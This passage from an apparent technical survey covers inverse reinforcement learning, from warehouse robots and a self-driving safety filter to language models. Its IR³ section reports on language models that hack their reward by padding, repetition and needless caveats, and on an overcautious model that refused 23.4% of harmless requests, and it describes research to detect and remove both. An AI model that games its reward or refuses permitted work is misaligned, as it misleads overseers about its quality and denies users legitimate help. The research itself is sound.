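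PAC-EIG comes with the first guarantee for requests to a demonstrator who makes mistakes. The average number of requests needed for a loss below ε with probability 1 − δ is at most

4h·A²(A−1)³S / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1−γ)ε))²),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and h measures the initial uncertainty. For a grid of 100 cells with four moves, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 1.5 trillion requests. In an experiment on a grid of that size with two starting cells, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached the same standard within 50. The guarantee shows that the method eventually succeeds, but it is no use for planning a worker's week.

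ActiveVaR fell behind in that experiment, but it roughly matched the new methods on smaller grids where the robot could start anywhere. Bajgar and colleagues still call it a strong option.

The warehouse company is choosing more between sites than between starting cells. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this choice with a learner that picks the environment for each new demonstration from a fixed set. When the learned reward is used in another environment from the set, its error shrinks roughly as 1/n after n demonstrations, regardless of the number of environments. In experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods. For an environment outside the set, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner receives.

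### Deciding when to stop

ActiveVaR's stopping limit is hard to choose in raw units of reward. Brown suggests dividing the loss by the best possible return, so that a VaR of 5% means the policy probably earns within 5% of that return.

Dividing the loss by the best return fails when that return is negative, as it is in the warehouse. At w = 0.9875, crossing loses 0.86 and the best return is −0.19, so the ratio is about −4.6. That is below the 5% threshold, so the robot would stop asking for demonstrations immediately. Trinh and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by the gap between the returns of the best policy and a random one, which is never negative.

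Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two simpler ones on four simulated tasks. One of the simpler rules is to stop when the policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations. The other is to hold back some demonstrations as a test and stop when the policy reproduces them. The researchers scored each rule from 0 to 1, deducting points for stopping too early or failing to stop in time.

In the grid and driving tasks, their rule scored close to 1 and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the rule with the held-back test. Stopping when the policy no longer changed sometimes needed even fewer demonstrations but was much less accurate. Three recordings of the worker's usual dry route would be enough to meet that condition, because each repeats what the last one showed.

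Eleven people taught a simulated robot by demonstrating one action at a time. The robot ended the teaching when it was confident that its loss was at most 30% of a random policy's. The people rated the result out of 5.

| | Trinh and colleagues' rule | Unchanged policy | Held-back test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Driving: share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
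| Grid: average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reductions in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. The human demonstrators needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated ones, which picked states at random. The researchers suspect that people chose more informative examples. In simulation, letting the robot choose the states reduced the number of demonstrations by only about 13%.

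For a company, the serious error is to stop asking for demonstrations too early. In a small simulated test, this happened less than 5% of the time until about a fifth of the demonstrations were suboptimal, then became more common. Among the study participants' demonstrations, 14% were suboptimal in the grid and 8% in driving, both below that threshold.

Trinh and colleagues also let the robot stop asking for demonstrations once it is confident that its new policy beats an existing one by a chosen percentage. A hospital might prefer this rule if its robot already has a safe factory policy. The rule worked about as well in their simulations, but it divides by the existing policy's return, so it too needs positive returns.

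All these rules depend on the posterior. If the engineer wrongly assumed β = 2, as in the earlier example, ActiveVaR would stop without requesting a trip at the second site.

### Filtering what the robot may do

A separate safety check can catch some errors that the posterior misses. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a system that the company Motional tested on public roads in Las Vegas. DriveIRL generates 50 to 150 possible paths for the car, rejects the unsafe ones, and picks the best of the rest using a reward learned from over 500 hours of expert driving.

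To check a path, the filter calculates what would happen if the car followed it for one second and then braked at 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle braked at 3.5 m/s². It rejects the path if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). If we ignore the filter's limit on how suddenly braking can start, the self-driving car needs 60 metres to stop and the car ahead needs 32. A path at steady speed therefore passes the check only if the initial gap is at least 29.4 metres.

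The self-driving car cannot choose a path that the filter rejects, even if the learned reward is wrong, but the filter can approve an unsafe path if its assumptions are wrong. For example, if the car ahead makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s², it halts after 14 metres, and the planned braking would end in a collision. The self-driving car would have to brake at about 4 m/s² to avoid it. The filter also relies on the car's sensors to detect what is in front.

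Phan-Minh and colleagues tested the system on 3,000 recorded traffic scenes. The filter reduced the collision rate from 0.3% to 0.1% and tailgating from 1.7% to 0.6%, with slightly less progress and comfort. Some of the remaining collisions may be artificial, because the recorded traffic couldn't react to the car. Removing possibly unsafe paths during training, before choosing which one to treat as the expert's, had a larger effect. Without this step, the collision rate was 3.6% instead of 0.1%.

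Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Las Vegas Strip, and the safety driver intervened twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the rules required it. These distances are too short to show that the filter made the difference, because even at the rate seen without it, about one in five runs of 6.9 miles would have no interventions for undesired behaviour.

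In the warehouse, a filter could reject any route past a blind doorway, a danger that the robot's features leave out, but only if someone had thought of the doorway first. A filter can also make the robot worse at its job. Banning wet cells would force the robot to take the detour at the second site, which loses more on average than crossing. A filter that checks one trip at a time couldn't enforce the rule that the robot uses each aisle on at most half its trips, unless it also kept a count.

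The engineer must also decide what the robot should do when no option passes the filter. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but a hospital robot that stops halfway through lifting a patient may cause the harm the filter was supposed to prevent.

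## Using inverse reinforcement learning on language models

The warehouse company may also want a language model to answer its drivers' safety questions. It could infer a reward from its safety officer's written replies, then train a model on that reward. Or it could buy a trained model and use IRL to infer the reward the model acts on, with the model's own replies as the demonstrations.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

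A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. A demonstration is a text written by the expert. Some researchers use a one-step version, where the state is the prompt and the action is the whole reply.

Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the transition probabilities are known exactly, except for the user's next message in a conversation. Knowing them avoids a weakness of IQ-Learn, which infers the wrong rewards when the engineer misjudges where an action leads. But the number of states is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token replies.

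Developers often finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a network learns a reward from these comparisons, using the same formula as T-REX, and the language model trains on that reward. IRL learns the reward from an expert's texts instead, usually by contrasting them with texts the model wrote, so nobody has to compare replies.

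### Training on a reward inferred from expert text

The usual way to copy an expert's writing is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each of the expert's tokens given the tokens before it. This is a form of behavioural cloning. As in other uses of behavioural cloning, errors can compound, because the model is trained to continue the expert's text but has to continue its own when it generates.

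At Google DeepMind, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote IQ-Learn as supervised fine-tuning with one extra term. For each expert token, the loss is

−ln π(a | s) + λ(V(s) + ln π(a | s) − γV(s′))².

The bracketed expression is, up to scale, the reward that IQ-Learn implies for the token, so λ controls how strongly training discourages large rewards. At λ = 0, only imitation remains. The extra term links each token's probability to the value of the text that follows, which plain imitation ignores.

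The method slightly improved the models' summarising, translation and school maths, and made their replies more varied. It can learn from the expert's text alone or also from text that the model generates during training. The table shows the time per training step on three sizes of T5, a Google language model.

| Milliseconds per step | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
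| IQ-Learn, expert text only | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| IQ-Learn, with generated text | 639 | 1,951 | 3,178 |
| GAIL, with generated text | 894 | 2,409 | 3,233 |

When trained only on expert text, IQ-Learn took 4 to 44% longer than fine-tuning. Having the model generate text during training made each step take three to five times as long as a fine-tuning step and hardly improved accuracy, although it made replies more varied. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that generating text during training helps language models less than practice helps robots because a language model can't undo a wrong token.

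Generated text did affect the quality of the reward. With it, the rank correlation between the learned reward and the usual measure of quality was 0.64 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for maths. The maths score depends only on the final number, so most of the text a reward could learn from does not affect the score.

### Rewards for reasoning

Language models have become better at reasoning largely through reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. No program can check whether a poem or a safety officer's advice is good, but experts have produced plenty of examples of both.

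*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, a method that trains one model as both a policy and a critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic sees that answer next to an expert's and tries to pick out the expert's. The policy earns a reward when the critic picks wrongly, and both earn a partial reward if the critic declares a tie. In an earlier version, the critic judged each answer alone, and training became unstable once the policy's answers were so good that the critic could only guess.

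RARO beat the best other methods without an answer checker by 13.7 percentage points in accuracy on a number puzzle and 8.2 points on harder maths. In poetry, its win rate against expert poems, as judged by GPT-5, was 19.1 points higher. However, RARO needs an expert's answer to the same question to reward an answer, so the company couldn't use it to score a reply to a question the officer had never answered.

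*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to written reasoning. The resulting method, R-AIRL, produces a reward that can score a reply by itself. Its critic learns to separate good reasoning from bad. The good examples are the expert's reasoning and any of the model's attempts that reach the expert's answer. The bad examples are the model's other attempts and expert reasoning with errors inserted.

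A small model's accuracy on school maths depended heavily on how the researchers chose good and bad examples. It was 31% when they labelled all expert text good and all model text bad, and 56% when they sorted attempts by their answers. With the simpler labels, the critic could rely on writing style. But for questions with one right answer, comparing an attempt with the expert's answer is nearly the same as using an answer checker, which the method is supposed to do without.

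The critic can score only the last token, every fifteenth token or every token. The table compares these versions with fine-tuning and with a reward from a real answer checker.

| Answers correct | School maths, Qwen2.5-7B | Mixed subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | Mixed subjects, Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1% | 48.1% | 47.2% |
| R-AIRL, last token | 85.8% | 48.5% | 43.3% |
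| R-AIRL, every 15 tokens | 78.8% | 50.6% | 36.6% |
| R-AIRL, every token | 38.4% | 43.8% | 37.9% |
| Answer checker | 89.0% | 53.5% | 48.4% |

The best version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and task, and the answer checker beat R-AIRL in all nine. Scoring every token would give the most information about where reasoning fails, but it was the least stable way to train. R-AIRL also needs more computation than fine-tuning, with three critic updates for every policy update.

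The finished reward can also be used to choose among answers. When a model wrote 16 answers and submitted the one with the highest reward, accuracy rose by up to 17.4 points. The largest gain came from the version that had fallen to 38.4%, while the best maths version gained only 3 points. Rewards learned with one model also improved the choice among a different model's answers in all 18 combinations that Fanconi and colleagues tried.

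### Learning the reward apart from any policy

RARO and R-AIRL learn the reward and the policy together. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this causes "Alignment Waste", because developers can't easily correct one model's safety training or reuse it in the next. They propose learning the reward from expert data alone. A scoring model would give high scores to expert examples and, where available, low scores to known bad ones. A separate adjustable function would turn the scores into rewards, so an engineer could change the reward without retraining the scoring model.

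Malomgré and Simoens also describe a process for maintaining the reward. Automated agents would search for situations that the reward scores incorrectly, and a person would review groups of similar errors. The computer would then test each correction against known good behaviour before accepting it.

The paper is mostly an argument, published in a conference track for speculative ideas, and it only proposes applying inverse reinforcement learning to language models. It illustrates the argument with a 3D toy world in which a model trained on a few expert samples extrapolated wrongly in one region and a later correction fixed the error. It also cites an earlier model by the same researchers that learned a signal for safe exploration from unlabelled data.

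T-REX shows that a reward can be learned before any policy exists. But R-AIRL's 18 successful transfers suggest that a reward learned together with a policy can sometimes be reused too, although using it to choose among finished answers is an easier test than using it to train a new model.

A score for resembling expert data also differs from a reward. The warehouse recordings contain many dry cells and no wet ones, so a wet cell would score low because it is missing from the data. The score wouldn't measure how many dry cells the worker would cross to avoid a wet one. An unusual but correct safety reply could also score low because it is rare in the data.

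### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

An auditor of a finished model has an advantage over someone studying a person. RLHF rewards good replies but penalises the model for moving away from its earlier version. If training fully succeeds, the probability of a reply y to a prompt x becomes

π_E(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(R(x,y)/κ) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the earlier version, κ is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This resembles the Boltzmann model, but it follows from the training method instead of from an assumption about psychology. If a reply's probability rose from 2% to 6%, its reward is κ·ln 3, or about 1.1κ, plus a constant shared by all replies to that prompt.

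In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues tested whether IRL could recover a known reward. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a linear reward to pairs of texts, each containing a non-toxic text from the trained model and a toxic one from the same model before this training. The recovered rewards sorted toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy. A real audit would be harder, because the auditors would not already know, as these researchers did, that the pairs should differ in toxicity.

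Training the smaller model on its recovered reward cut the probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.2%, similar to the 6.7% reached with the original reward. But when the original training had gone badly, the recovered reward was right only 50% of the time, and training on it raised the probability to 16.5%.

Eight versions of the recovered reward sorted sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because a developer can pick a stricter or more lenient reward. It is less helpful to an auditor, who wants to know which reward the model acts on.

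Several of the same researchers then applied Bayesian IRL in *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025), calculating a posterior over linear rewards for models of up to 8 billion parameters. They split the data into five parts and used the posterior from each part as the prior for the next. A policy trained on the posterior's average reward after the first part avoided toxic words but produced repetitive, broken-off text. Training with later posteriors reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward. On helpfulness, which is harder to define, the recovered reward gave the right reply a higher score in about 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

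Bou and colleagues also found that the uncertainty about a text's reward rose with its distance from the training texts, with a correlation of 0.989. Their formula almost guarantees this, because they treat the weights as independent and scale the features to average zero. The variance of the reward is then Σσᵢ²φᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i and φᵢ is the text's scaled value for feature i, so it grows as a text becomes less typical. The uncertainty can flag unfamiliar texts, but it isn't evidence that the reward is right for familiar ones.

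### IR³: finding and removing reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what people wanted, as when a chatbot pads its replies because the reward favours length. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to find the parts of a recovered reward that cause this and remove them. Their method has four stages:

1. For each prompt, the computer collects one reply from the trained model and four from its earlier version. A network learns a reward that picks out the trained model's reply, with probability exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ). The unknown Z(x) cancels, so this stage needs no reinforcement learning.
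2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal numbers as a few active features out of many, splits the reward into a sum. Each feature adds or subtracts a definite amount.
3. The computer compares each feature's contribution on known hacked replies with its usual contribution. It flags features that raise the reward by at least two standard deviations more than usual.
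4. The language model trains again with the flagged features removed, penalised or capped. A cheaper option is to fine-tune it on its own best replies under the corrected reward.

Suppose a feature for repeating the question usually adds 0.2 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and adds 1.1 on hacked replies. The method flags the feature because 1.1 is three standard deviations above normal.

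To test the first stage, Beigi and colleagues trained the 2023 model Llama-2-7B on five known rewards. The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 or above for all five. Policies trained on the recovered rewards won 46 to 49% of comparisons with the original policies, so their replies were nearly as good.

In a model with a bias towards length, the third stage flagged 22 features, including ones for padding, repetition and unnecessary caveats. In an overcautious model, it flagged 19, including ones for stock refusals and hedging. GPT-4o wrote the features' descriptions after reading the texts that activated each one most. Across three kinds of hacking, a randomly chosen hacked reply had a higher total from the flagged features than a normal one 86 to 91% of the time. For simple rules, such as checking length,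 the figure was 58 to 79%.

The next table shows the effect of training the model again. The first column is the gap between the reward the model trained on and a more trustworthy reward, so a smaller number means less reward hacking. The gap and the refusal rates come from different experiments.

| | Reward gap | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
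| InfoRM, an earlier method | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| IR³, flagged features removed | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| IR³, flagged features penalised | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| IR³, fine-tuning on best replies | 0.71 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

These are large improvements, but the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking it is meant to find. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against faults nobody has anticipated. An auditor could still check the other features for suspicious ones, but the experiments don't test how well that works.

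### The four criticisms applied to text

The shortage of demonstrations is a smaller problem for text than for robots. Experts have already written a great deal, and an auditor can generate as many replies from a model as the computing budget allows. IR³ used 50,000 pairs of replies. Bad examples are harder to get. R-AIRL needed inserted errors, and IR³ needed hacked replies. The "expert" demonstrations may also not come from experts. Language models wrote them for two of R-AIRL's three sets of questions, though doctors checked the quality of the medical ones.

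The compute needed for the inner loop is a bigger problem, because solving the task for one candidate reward means training a language model. Beigi and colleagues estimate that correcting a 7-billion-parameter model once by reinforcement learning takes 20 to 50 GPU-hours. At 20 GPU-hours each, the 10,000 candidate rewards of classical Bayesian IRL would take about 23 GPU-years, even for a model this small by current standards. All the methods above avoid a full training run for each candidate by updating the reward and policy together or by learning the reward from a fixed set of texts. Auditing therefore takes fairly little compute unless the auditor checks a reward by training a model on it.

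Opacity is also worse, because R-AIRL's reward is a language model as large as the policy and so is no longer simpler to read. Its scores can still help locate a mistake. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions, inserted one error into each, and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. At best, this located the error 86.1% of the time, using blocks of 15 tokens, where chance would give 56%. A stricter test, which required a location within one token of the error, gave 48 to 66%, against about 12% by chance. The reward model had trained on the same kinds of error, wrong numbers and swapped operators, so other mistakes may be harder to find.

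Writing the reward as code, as Sapora and colleagues do, requires a rule for identifying success, and open-ended replies rarely have one. But a narrower question can still have a readable answer. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked language models what someone would say in situations such as judging a friend's bad cake. They explained the choices with a psychological model of politeness, which has separate weights for being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. Their Bayesian method gives a range for each weight and needs only the language models' answers, so it works on closed commercial models. But the models could choose from only eight replies, such as "not amazing", so the weights describe one kind of social situation.

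Few of these methods estimate the uncertainty in the reward they infer. RARO, R-AIRL and IR³ each return a single reward. Bou and colleagues calculate a posterior and report that its predictions about which reply is better are well calibrated, but this doesn't show that its credible regions contain the true reward as often as they should. Treating the weights as independent also tends to make a posterior too narrow, which would make a safety bound too optimistic.

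They do not calculate such a bound, although their linear reward would make it easy to do so as Bayesian REX does. The bound would still not account for anything the features leave out, which for text could include the difference between a correct safety instruction and a fluent but wrong one.
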